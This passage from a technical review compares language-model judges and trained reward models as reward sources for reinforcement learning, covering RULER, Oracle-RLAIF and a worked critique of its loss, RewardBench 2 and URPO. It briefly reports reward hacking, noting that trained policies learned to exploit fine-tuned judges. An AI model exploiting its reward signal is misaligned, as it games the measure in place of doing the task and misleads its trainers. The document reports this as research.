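A negative weight marks a fault. If the weights are 5, 3, 2 and −2, an answer that satisfies the first and third criteria and has the fault receives (5 + 2 − 2)/10, or 0.5. GRPO used these rewards in groups of eight answers.

Zhang and colleagues ran this training with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as judge and with the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, neither of them trained for the task. In one version the judge gave true-or-false verdicts, and in another it rated each criterion from 0 to 10. Across both versions, both policies and four benchmarks, the stronger judge led to the higher average score in 15 of 16 comparisons. Many of the gains are small. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, using the stronger judge raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 0.260 to 0.261 with true-or-false verdicts and from 0.252 to 0.269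 with ratings. The grader was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as the stronger judge, so the two may favor similar responses.

The advantage also disappeared when the judge gave its verdict before its critique. GPT-OSS-20B led in three of eight comparisons, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct led in four, and they tied in one. Changing the order of the judge's output thus helped about as much as replacing the judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may be misled by its own faulty critique, which cannot happen if the verdict comes first.

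*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A half-billion-parameter policy trained with a modified objective and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge performed as well as one trained with the ordinary objective and a stronger, 4-billion-parameter judge. The first took 84 minutes to train and the second took 88. Switching to a stronger judge is easy, but other ways of improving the policy may take less compute.

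These judges are all far weaker than the strongest models of 2026. The experiments only swap one small judge for another, so switching to a frontier model could bring a larger or smaller gain.

### RULER and groups of agent runs

OpenPipe designed RULER (Relative Universal LLM-Elicited Rewards) for agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps, often by using tools. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the judge receives the records of all the attempts in one prompt. RULER includes their shared opening, such as the instructions to the agent, only once. The judge infers the goal from those instructions, explains its view of each attempt and gives each one a score from 0 to 1. A trainer can therefore start without labelled data or a reward function written for the task. Other methods that use a general model as a ranker, such as Oracle-RLAIF, have it return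 an order instead of scores.

In OpenPipe's demonstration, three answers to a request for a joke about computers score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The advantages depend on the gaps between the scores as well as their order, so OpenPipe's documentation is not quite right that only the relative ranking matters to GRPO. If the middle answer had scored 0.8, the order would have been the same, but the advantages would have been 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40.

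OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight attempts, because very large groups can confuse the judge. The trainer selects the judge by name in one line of code. The examples include OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and an open-weight Qwen model running on the trainer's own machine. According to OpenPipe, cheaper models such as Qwen3 32B often work well.

In *Show HN*, a launch post on Hacker News, OpenPipe's co-founder kcorbitt reported that small Qwen 2.5 models trained with RULER beat the best prompted frontier model on all four production tasks tested. They also beat models trained with hand-written reward functions on three of the tasks, by a margin the documentation calls slight. These figures come from the developer, which has an interest in them because W&B now offers RULER as part of a commercial training service.

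A hand-written reward function is also limited by its author's skill, so beating one shows less than beating a reward model trained on good data. Order bias is another open question. When a reader asked about it, kcorbitt replied that RULER did nothing to counter it, though one could judge each group several times in different orders. He also planned to check whether an attempt's position affects its average score.

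### What the judge has to be good at

The judge does not need to be a better all-round model than the policy. In Lee and colleagues' helpfulness experiment, the two started as the same checkpoint, and people still preferred the trained policy's replies in 66% of comparisons. The policy draws each word at random as it writes and may commit early to a bad beginning, whereas the judge reads the finished reply and can see where that beginning led. A model can therefore recognise weaknesses in replies it would have written itself, and training makes such replies less likely.

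The judge also doesn't have to be right nearly every time. With the 62.7% accuracy of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a judge comparing 1,000 pairs would push the policy the right way 627 times and the wrong way 373 times, a net gain of 254. At PaLM 2 Large's 78.0%, the net gain would be 560. If the errors are random, the weaker judge's signal points in the same direction at a little under half the strength, and more data can make up for the difference. In Lee and colleagues' canonical runs, people preferred the policy to the baseline 68% of the time with the small labeller and 71% with the large one, a difference that was not statistically significant. But errors that all favour the same feature, such as length, do not cancel out, and more data only makes the policy learn to produce that feature faster.

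A judge's most important ability is telling apart the current policy's answers, and accuracy on fixed test pairs is an imperfect measure of it. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's true-or-false verdicts with its ratings from 0 to 10, using the majority opinion of three stronger models as the standard. The ratings were less accurate in all four settings but produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they led to fewer ties within a group.

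Judging tends to be easier than answering when the evidence is in front of the judge. A judge with both a post and its summary can detect that the summary leaves out the main point, even if it could not write a good summary itself. A reader can likewise check whether the bear in the story befriended a seal and went home. Written criteria also help. In Zhang and colleagues' training, the judge had a list of what a good medical answer should contain, which the policy did not have, so a 3-billion-parameter judge could check for points that it might not have included in its own answer.

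This advantage shrinks when the judge has to solve the problem to know whether the answer is right. A long proof may look convincing and fail at one step. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 88.1% in Garg and colleagues' tests, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 56.2%. The smaller model was probably not better at checking mathematics. On RM-Bench, which tests judges with subtle errors and differences of style, it scored 47.6% in mathematics, no better than guessing, while the Qwen model scored 58.2%.

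A model that solves problems well may still judge solutions poorly. Garg and colleagues tested four models specialised in mathematics, and all four judged worse than a general instruction-tuned model. They suspect that these models had learned to write long solutions and had become worse at answering yes-or-no questions. In mathematics, GPT-4o-mini did better when it compared two solutions (73.4%) than when it gave each a separate "Yes" score (59.5%), perhaps because the point where the solutions diverge shows where to look for a mistake.

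A judge also needs to be more capable as training progresses. Early stories about the bear may leave out the seal or end before the journey home, and almost any model can spot these faults. Later, all eight stories may meet the request and differ only in pace or humour. A judge that was good enough at the start may then give mostly ties and noise.

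## Oracle-RLAIF: a closed model as the ranker

In *Oracle-RLAIF*, Shi, Glatt and colleagues (2025) designed a training loop whose judge can be a model available only through a vendor's service. The policy is a video-language model with 7 billion parameters that answers questions about videos. The judge, GPT-4o, is a closed OpenAI model from 2024. It ranks the policy's answers during training, so the loop needs no reward model.

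The ranker is called an "oracle" because the method treats its rankings as the truth. Shi and colleagues assume that it can order answers correctly given the question and the video. The oracle can be a commercial model or an older in-house system, as long as it can rank answers. Ranking is easier than what a reward model has to do, which is to return consistent scores for any question and any answer.

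### VLM-RLAIF and its reward model

Shi and colleagues set out to improve VLM-RLAIF, a method that Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024) developed in *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* to stop video models from describing things that a video doesn't show. In one example, a man finishes a drink, picks up his ax and goes back to chopping wood. VLM-SFT, a model trained only by imitation, answered that he walks over to a woman and starts talking to her.

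In VLM-RLAIF, a form of canonical RLAIF, VLM-SFT answers each question twice and then judges which answer is better. A model that misreads a video when it answers may misread it again when it judges, so Ahn and colleagues cut each video into clips of up to 20 frames, had VLM-SFT describe every clip, and added the descriptions to the judging prompt. In a weightlifting video, one answer claimed that the man failed to lift 100 kg. According to the description, he succeeded at every weight up to 101 kg, so the judge chose the other answer. Because the descriptions come from the same model as the answers, they give the judge more text but no independent view of the video.

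Ahn and colleagues collected 40,000 such comparisons and trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on them. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using about 100,000 prompts. The value model started as a copy of the reward model.

On a benchmark of written answers about videos, VLM-SFT scored 2.79 for correctness. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 3.26 without the descriptions and 3.63 with them. The size of the reward model mattered less than the descriptions. Using a version with 7 billion parameters lowered the policy's accuracy by 1.2 to 2.0 points on three sets of questions, where the total gain over VLM-SFT was 9 to 13 points.

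### One question through the loop

Oracle-RLAIF starts from the same VLM-SFT checkpoint. Suppose the question is what the man does after he finishes his drink. The policy first samples five answers:

- A: he picks up the ax and goes on chopping wood.
- B: he goes back to work.
- C: he puts down his glass.
- D: he looks around.
- E: he talks to a woman.

GPT-4o then receives the question, the visual input and all five answers, and ranks the answers by quality and how well they fit the video. Suppose its order is A, B, C, D, E.

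Next, in a step that the ranking methods described earlier don't have, the trainer computes how likely the policy was to write each answer by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the policy gave to the words. Sorting the answers by this total produces a second ranking, which Shi and colleagues interpret as the policy's confidence in its answers. Suppose the policy was most likely to write E and least likely to write A, with the other three in the same places as in GPT-4o's order.

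Finally, the loss compares the two rankings and turns the mismatch into an advantage for each answer. The aim is to make the policy more confident in the answers that GPT-4o ranks higher. Shi and colleagues use the name GRPO_rank for this variant of GRPO.

The policy's ranking depends on length as well as confidence. Every word adds a negative number to the total, so long answers tend to rank low. If the policy gives each word a probability of 0.6, a five-word answer totals −2.6 and a fifteen-word answer totals −7.7. A detailed answer can therefore rank last even if the policy gives its words the same probability as those in shorter answers.

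Like direct RLAIF, Oracle-RLAIF needs its judge throughout training. If it used the same 100,000 prompts as VLM-RLAIF's reinforcement learning, one pass would take 100,000 calls to GPT-4o, each with five answers and images from a video, whereas VLM-RLAIF used 40,000 comparisons.

### Three sets of questions graded by GPT-3.5-Turbo

Shi and colleagues first tested their policy on MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and ActivityNet-QA, three collections of questions about short videos. The policy answers in its own words, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, judges whether the answer matches the reference. They also tried to reproduce VLM-RLAIF, and Oracle-RLAIF beat the reproduction by 5.0, 6.6 and 1.9 points, respectively. The table lists these results, in percent, beside the figures Ahn and colleagues published.

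| Question set | VLM-SFT, published | VLM-RLAIF, reproduced | Oracle-RLAIF | VLM-RLAIF, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 67.2 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| MSRVTT-QA | 52.4 | 54.2 | 60.8 | 63.0 |
| ActivityNet-QA | 44.1 | 46.1 | 48.0 | 57.3 |

The reproduction of VLM-RLAIF was weak, scoring only 1.3 to 2.0 points above the published VLM-SFT scores, whereas the original scored 9.2 to 13.2 points above them. The published VLM-RLAIF also outscores Oracle-RLAIF on all three sets. Shi and colleagues explain that the public code lacked some key scripts. They also left ActivityNet captions out of the reward model's training because they considered it unfair to train on them and then test on ActivityNet-QA. This omission may account for much of the 9.3-point gap on that set, but it is a less obvious explanation for the gaps on the other two.

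Part of the difference could also come from the grader. *FreeVA* (2024) documents that OpenAI has pointed the alias "GPT-3.5-Turbo" to different versions over time, with a large effect on scores for these question sets. For this reason, *SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5* (2025) warns against comparing its results with earlier ones graded by another version. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024) found that absolute scores shifted greatly between versions, but the ranking of models by average accuracy stayed consistent.

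The comparison with the reproduction is the fairer measurement if the same version of the grader scored both models, because the published VLM-RLAIF figures may come from a different grader. But the reproduction, unlike the published figures, was too weak to represent VLM-RLAIF properly. Neither comparison shows that GPT-4o's rankings are a better training signal than a good reward model.

### Video-MME

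The second test avoids both problems. Video-MME is a multiple-choice benchmark, so no language model has to grade the answers. Shi and colleagues also used the trained VLM-RLAIF model released by Ahn and colleagues, rather than their own reproduction of it.

| Policy | Accuracy on Video-MME |
|---|---|
| VLM-SFT, the common starting point | 37.5% |
| VLM-RLAIF, released model | 36.9% |
| Oracle-RLAIF with PaliGemma 2 as ranker | 39.9% |
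| Oracle-DPO | 41.4% |
| Oracle-RLAIF with GPT-4o as ranker | 43.2% |

Oracle-RLAIF scores 6.3 points higher than VLM-RLAIF. VLM-RLAIF scores slightly below the model it started from, although it gained about ten points or more on the question sets with written answers. Its training may have improved the wording of its answers, or how well they fit GPT-3.5-Turbo's grading, more than its understanding of videos.

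The printed overall score for VLM-SFT, 37.5%, appears to be too low. The overall scores are plain averages of twelve category scores, and VLM-SFT's category scores average 39.3%. With 39.3% as the baseline, Oracle-RLAIF's gain from training falls from 5.7 points to 3.9, and the gain with PaliGemma 2 falls from 2.4 points to 0.6. Oracle-RLAIF's lead over VLM-RLAIF stays the same.

GPT-4o is much better at the task than the policy it trains. *SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5* lists its accuracy on Video-MME without subtitles as 71.9%. A ranking conveys only a small part of this ability to the policy. If all five answers misidentify what the man does, GPT-4o can rank the least bad one first, but it can't supply the correct answer.

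Oracle-RLAIF does not lead in every category. An earlier version of the paper gives detailed scores for a policy that averaged 42.4%. Its largest gains in accuracy over VLM-RLAIF were in temporal perception (71.0% against 49.8%) and action recognition (39.0% against 27.3%). It scored lower than VLM-RLAIF in spatial reasoning (51.2% against 55.0%), spatial perception (32.5% against 35.1%) and summarising information (48.5% against 49.4%). Shi and colleagues suggest, without testing the explanation, that questions in these categories are more ambiguous or abstract, such as which holiday a video was probably recorded on, and that relative rankings help less with them.

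A plain average gives a category with few questions as much weight as one with many. In the earlier version, temporal perception alone contributes 1.8 points to an average lead of about 5.5. Someone training a model for spatial questions would have had no reason to prefer this policy.

### What produced the gain

Oracle-RLAIF differs from VLM-RLAIF in several ways, so comparing their results doesn't show which change mattered. It uses GPT-4o instead of a reward model trained on VLM-SFT's judgments, rankings instead of scores, five answers per question instead of two, and GRPO_rank instead of PPO. Three further experiments keep more of these factors constant.

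Oracle-DPO trains the policy on the oracle's preferences with DPO instead of GRPO_rank. It reaches 41.4%, 1.8 points below the GRPO_rank version. Oracle-DPO therefore achieves over half the improvement without the new loss, whether measured from the printed baseline (3.9 of 5.7 points) or the corrected one (2.1 of 3.9).

Replacing GPT-4o with PaliGemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, as the ranker while keeping the same loss lowers accuracy by 3.3 points to 39.9%. PaliGemma 2 is a weaker model than GPT-4o, so the drop doesn't show that open-weight rankers are worse in general, and a stronger one might close the gap. The result mainly indicates that ranker quality matters and that a weak ranker may add little to the starting model.

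The remaining ablation is the best-controlled comparison of a general judge with a trained one. Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with VLM-RLAIF's reward model and kept GRPO_rank. The reward model can serve as a ranker without any changes, because sorting its five scores gives an order. Both runs use the same starting checkpoint, group sampling and loss, so only the source of the ranking differs. The main comparison with VLM-RLAIF also changes the learning algorithm, so the policy could improve because GRPO_rank works better than PPO, even if GPT-4o ranked no better than the reward model.

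Shi and colleagues show the result of this ablation in a chart but give no numbers in the text. Even a large lead for GPT-4o would not show that reward models in general are a poor way to pass on a judge's preferences, because GPT-4o would have beaten only one particular reward model. That model dates from early 2024 and learned from 40,000 comparisons made by VLM-SFT, the model that the training is supposed to improve. GPT-4o's rankings might be better only because it understands videos better.

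To separate these explanations, researchers could have GPT-4o compare pairs of answers, fit a reward model to its choices, and use that reward model as the ranker with the same loss. GPT-4o's preferences would then guide both policies, directly in one case and through a reward model in the other. Lee and colleagues' experiment on summaries came closer to this design. Anyone can at least repeat the existing ablation with the reward model's adapter, a set of added weights that adjusts a base model, which is on Hugging Face as SNUMPR's *vlm_rm_13b_lora*.

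The earlier version of the paper leaves closed commercial models to future work, so its 42.4% came from a different kind of ranker. The later version's 43.2%, with GPT-4o as the ranker, is only 0.8 points higher. Other details may have changed between the versions, but these figures are little reason to think that most of the gain depends on a closed model.

### The loss as printed

The experiments test the code Shi and colleagues ran, which may differ from the formulas in the paper. Implementing those formulas literally could push the policy toward worse answers.

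GRPO_rank builds its advantages on discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure from search engines that gives less credit to results further down a list. Counting ranks from 0, the printed formula is

D(r) = 1 / ((1 + r) × log₂(2 + r))

Each answer has a penalty that compares its place in the policy's ranking with its place in the oracle's. Subtracting this penalty from the group's average gives the advantage:

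penalty = 1 − D(policy's rank) / D(oracle's rank)

advantage = average penalty in the group − penalty

The discount penalizes mistakes at the top of the list more heavily. Shi and colleagues argue that the top answer is the one a user sees, and that judges often do little better than chance at ordering several similar bad answers.

The numbers in the paper's appendix do not follow from the printed formula. For ranks 0 to 4, the appendix gives D as 1, 0.7925, 0.6667, 0.5805 and 0.5170. The formula gives 1, 0.315, 0.167, 0.108 and 0.077. The appendix values fit a different expression,

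D(r) = log₂(2 + r) / (1 + r)

which multiplies by the logarithm where the printed formula divides by it. One example in the main text fits neither. It concerns an answer that the oracle ranks 4 and the policy ranks 3, and it gives a penalty of 0.0243. The appendix expression makes this penalty −0.12, and the printed formula makes it −0.39.

Another discrepancy is that the penalty can be negative, although Shi and colleagues state that it always lies between 0 and 1. The penalty becomes a bonus when the policy ranks an answer higher than the oracle does, because the quotient then exceeds 1.

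The appendix does not show this because it never works through a complete group. It takes one answer that the oracle ranks first, lists the penalties for all five places the policy could give it, and averages them to 0.2887. But in a real group, the oracle can rank only one answer first. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, applies the formulas to the five answers about the man with the ax. The last column shows what ordinary GRPO would produce from evenly spaced rewards based on the oracle's ranks.

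| Answer | Oracle's rank | Policy's rank | Advantage, appendix values | Advantage, printed formula | Advantage, ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | −0.57 | −3.12 | 1.41 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −0.09 | −2.20 | 0.71 |
| C | 2 | 2 | −0.09 | −2.20 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 | −0.09 | −2.20 | −0.71 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 0.84 | 9.72 | −1.41 |

With the appendix values, A's penalty is 1 − 0.517 = 0.483, E's is 1 − 1/0.517 = −0.934, and the other three penalties are zero. The average penalty is −0.090, so A's advantage is −0.090 − 0.483 = −0.57 and E's is −0.090 + 0.934 = 0.84. The printed formula gives the same signs but much larger magnitudes.

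On these figures, GRPO would train the policy toward the response GPT-4o ranked last, that the man talks to a woman, and away from the one it ranked first, that he goes on chopping wood. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for translation, points out that any inversion in a judge's ranking misleads GRPO in this way. Here, though, GPT-4o's ranking is correct, and the loss inverts it.

This happens because the penalty measures the policy's mistake but is used as if it measured the answer's quality. A has a high penalty because the policy underrated it, so the update should make A more probable. But a policy-gradient method applies the advantage to the answer itself, and a negative advantage makes that answer less probable.

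The example is typical. Each rank occurs exactly once in each list, so the product of the five quotients is always 1. Positive numbers whose product is 1 have an average of at least 1, so the average penalty is never above zero. An answer that the policy underrates has a positive penalty, so its advantage must be negative. If the update maximises the objective, it makes every such answer less probable, however highly the oracle ranks it.

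The paper's text describes maximising a clipped objective, but its algorithm listing treats the same equation as a loss to minimise. Minimising it would reverse the advantages.

Minimising would correct A and E in the example but cause other problems. The equation subtracts the KL penalty and adds a bonus for entropy, the variety of the policy's output, because both terms are meant for maximisation. Minimising the whole expression would reward the policy for moving away from its earlier version and for becoming less varied. Clipping would also stop restraining the policy's updates, because it limits only changes that raise the objective.

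Even without those terms, minimising the loss would not always favour good answers, because the loss in this form corrects the order of the policy's probabilities. Suppose the policy ranks the five answers correctly except that it puts B above A. With the appendix values, A's advantage is −0.22, B's is 0.25 and the others' are −0.01. Minimising the loss makes A more probable, as it should, but makes B less probable, although B is the second-best answer. It also makes C, D and E slightly more probable.

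Making the oracle's rank the numerator and the policy's rank the denominator would give the right signs in the first example under ordinary maximisation, with an advantage of 0.84 for A and −0.57 for E. But this would contradict the appendix table, where the policy's rank is the numerator.

Shi and colleagues probably did not run a version that consistently promoted the worst answers, because that should have made their policy less accurate than VLM-SFT, and it became more accurate. Their code may minimise only the part of the expression with the advantages, or it may compute the penalty differently. Without checking the code, we can't tell which, so the accuracy figures are evidence for GPT-4o's rankings combined with an unknown update rule.

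A trainer can use a closed model as a ranker without GRPO_rank. Ordinary GRPO with evenly spaced ranks as rewards gives A the highest advantage and E the lowest, whatever probabilities the policy assigned them. It also continues to train the policy when the policy's ranking matches GPT-4o's. In that case, GRPO_rank gives every response in the group an advantage of zero, even if the policy is only slightly more likely to write A than E.

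## The view that a trained evaluator is still needed

A generally capable judge may still disagree with the people whose preferences the trainer cares about. A hospital may want short replies that refer doubtful cases to a doctor, while a general judge may give higher scores to long ones that cover every possibility. The trainer can describe the hospital's preference in a prompt, but doctors may find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to state every rule behind the choice. An evaluator trained on thousands of such choices can learn rules that nobody wrote down.

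A trained evaluator can also be small, so each judgement costs little. Its owner can correct its mistakes by adding examples to its training data. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* notes that a reward model can be more accurate and cheaper to run than a general judge if it has enough training data from the task.

### Teaching a language model to judge

The reward models described so far return only a number. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator that still works as a language model. A generative reward model reads two answers, can reason about them in writing, and then names the better one.

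Mahan and colleagues began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a set of labelled pairs. For each pair, the model generated several pieces of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to favour reasoning whose verdict matched the label over reasoning whose verdict did not. The model generated both kinds of reasoning itself, so nobody had to write examples.

They did this with the datasets UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs of answers to general requests, and UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They tested each judge on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, whose pairs come from elsewhere. In every test, the judge gave 32 verdicts per pair, and the majority decided.

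| Training data | Test | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 67.75% | 73.9% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| UltraInteract | Held-out UltraInteract pairs | 68.8% | 90.2% |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning | 76.6% | 87.2% |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench, other categories | 78.0% | 75.0% |

In one example, a user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer was "Dolphin and shark", and the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge chose the longer list because it was more detailed. The trained judge chose the shorter answer, which named two animals as the user had asked.

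The gain depended on the training method. When Mahan and colleagues trained the model only to imitate its own successful reasoning, without failed attempts for contrast, it stayed at 67.4% on UltraFeedback. The training data mattered too. A conventional reward model trained on UltraInteract reached about 94% on held-out pairs, higher than the generative model, but did worse than guessing on the reasoning part of RewardBench. An evaluator can therefore score very well on data like its training data and still be less reliable than an untrained model on other data.

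UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, so the results on that dataset show that a judge can learn that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

### Agreement before and after fine-tuning

More recent evidence comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues' *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight OpenAI model, as the preference oracle and measured how closely smaller Qwen3 models agreed with it. The oracle scored answers from 0 to 9, and about 164,000 of its scores served as training data.

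For scores, Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

They report it multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For judges that compare two answers, they report how often the judge picked the same answer as the oracle.

| Judge | Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
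|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, scoring | Alpha × 100 | 41.73 | 87.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, comparing pairs | Accuracy | 79.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, comparing pairs after reasoning | Accuracy | 85.0% | 94.8% |

The jump in alpha from 41.73 to 87.82 probably overstates how much fine-tuning helps GRPO. If a judge scores every answer two points higher than the oracle does, alpha on a numerical scale counts the shift as disagreement, but GRPO's advantages don't change. Fine-tuning teaches a judge both the oracle's scale and its preferences, and only the preferences affect the policy.

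The pairwise results don't have this problem. Fine-tuning the judge that answered directly halved its error rate, from 20.2% to 10.0%. Letting the untrained judge reason first lowered the rate to 15.0%, about half the improvement from fine-tuning. Combining fine-tuning and reasoning lowered it to 5.2%.

This experiment treats gpt-oss-120b's judgements as correct by definition, so a trainer who wanted its preferences could prompt it directly without fine-tuning anything. The results show that a small model can learn a specific standard that prompting alone did not give it, but they do not show how far a frontier model's judgements are from those of a hospital's doctors. Agreement on fixed test data also does not guarantee that a judge will be useful for training, since the policies that Liu and colleagues trained learned to exploit the fine-tuned judges.

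### Trained and general judges on the same tests

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares many reward models and general judges on the same 1,865 prompts, which cover six domains. In five domains, a judge has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing would score 25%. The sixth, "Ties", has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge does well there if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

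| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | Claude Opus 4 (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| **Average** | **84.1** | **79.5** | **76.5** |

The reward model has only 8 billion parameters, yet it leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 4.6 points. Nearly two-thirds of that lead comes from the Focus domain, which tests whether a judge can detect that an answer has drifted off topic. Malik and colleagues made the wrong answers for this domain by having a language model answer a slightly altered prompt. In mathematics, where a judge may have to solve the problem, Gemini leads by 12.2 points. A judge's score in the relevant domain is therefore more useful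 to a trainer than its average.

These general judges date from the first half of 2025, and general models have been improving quickly. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 64.7 on the same benchmark. Malik and colleagues list its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 75.4, though differences in prompting may explain part of the gain. *Skill-RM* reports a large lead for the best reward model, 85.6 against 68.0 on average over three benchmarks. But it compares reward models with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that lead is weak evidence about current general models.

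*LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests a newer general judge and reports a different result. On preferences between legal answers, general models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen3 families beat most of the fine-tuned reward models, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at nearly 87. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that good legal preference data are scarce and training on general preferences hardly carries over to law. The case for a trained evaluator depends on having data from the task, without which training may bring no benefit.

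A high benchmark score, even with the right kind of data, is not enough to choose an evaluator. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can guide PPO much less well if it comes from a different model family than the policy, whatever its benchmark score. Someone training a reward model can avoid this mismatch by starting from the policy's own family. The result concerns trained reward models, so it does not show whether a prompted judge from another family has the same disadvantage.

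### How long a trained judge stays accurate

Lee and colleagues pointed out that a reward model can go stale during a single training run. Reusing an evaluator across several runs causes a similar problem when a new policy writes better answers than the ones the evaluator learned from. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with difficult mathematics problems.

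They divided nine models into a weak group of mostly older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems on the first attempt, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model. They trained three judges on pairs from the weak models, using three methods, and tested them on pairs from both groups. In all nine cases, the judges were less accurate on the strong models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

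The strong models' solutions might be harder to judge, but two further results suggest that the judges' training data also matter. Judges trained on the strong models' solutions were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those solutions than judges trained on the weak models' solutions. In eight of nine cases, the judges trained on the strong models' solutions also did better on those solutions than on the weak models' solutions.

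A trainer can replace an old judge or continue training it on newer answers. Singh and colleagues compared the two options for judges trained with DPO. The gains are in percentage points of accuracy on the strong models' solutions, compared with the old judge:

| Judge | New judge trained on newer answers | Old judge trained further on newer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 4.3 | 4.3 |
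| Mistral-24B | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Continued training achieved all or most of the gain for two of the judges and about half of it for Llama. This supports the claim that new data can correct a trained evaluator's errors. But the experiment compares trained judges only with one another, so it does not show whether a general judge would also be less accurate on newer answers.

In 17 of 18 cases, the judges did worse on questions absent from their training data than on new solutions to questions they had already seen. The largest drop was 10.2 points. A trainer who knows which prompts the policy will be trained on can reduce this drop by collecting the judge's training comparisons on those prompts.

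### A policy that learns to judge its own answers

Another way to keep an evaluator up to date is to train it together with the policy. In *URPO* (Unified Reward & Policy Optimization), Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one model as both policy and evaluator. They trained it with GRPO on preference data, open-ended requests, and mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

The preference data teach the model to judge. It reads several answers and writes a score for each. The reward is Kendall's tau, which compares the order of its scores with the labelled order:

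τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose the labels rank four bear stories A, B, C, D and the model's scores rank them A, C, B, D. The scores put five of the six pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so the reward is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. For an open-ended request, the model writes eight answers, reads them all in one prompt and scores them. GRPO uses those scores as rewards. Lu and colleagues left out open-ended requests for the first 100 training steps, so that the model could learn to judge before its scores affected its own answers.

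Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval. Training with a separate generative reward model scored 42.24, and training with a conventional one scored 36.40, below the starting model's 41.61. On AIME, a mathematics competition, URPO scored 16.46, compared with 12.08 for the separate generative reward model. The advantage was less consistent with Qwen3-8B, where URPO led on AlpacaEval but was slightly behind on the mathematics average.

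Lu and colleagues also report that the model became a better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench. But the version that scored 85.15 was trained without open-ended requests and scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. The other headline result, 44.84, comes from a different model.

The URPO model trained without preference data scored 62.39 on RewardBench, far below the 78.50 of the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model. Training the starting model to solve problems and score its own answers did not make it a good judge. URPO removes the separate reward model, but it still needs labelled preferences to train the evaluator.

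### Rubrics as a substitute for training

Defenders of general judges can reply that the trainer should write the missing standard as a rubric, like the weighted criteria that Zhang and colleagues gave their judges. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers and, in mathematics, can penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct answer.

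In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, working from reference answers. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, to avoid overcorrection. A judge that checks only the arithmetic could reward an answer that recommends the full dose. Of the rubric's 22 points, 5 are for the safer dose and 4 are for explaining the partial correction, so that answer would lose at least 9 points.

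Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as a general judge. In their most successful method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. An ablation on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which have criteria written by physicians, compared different kinds of help for the judge:

| What the judge received besides the question and answer | Policy's score |
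|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

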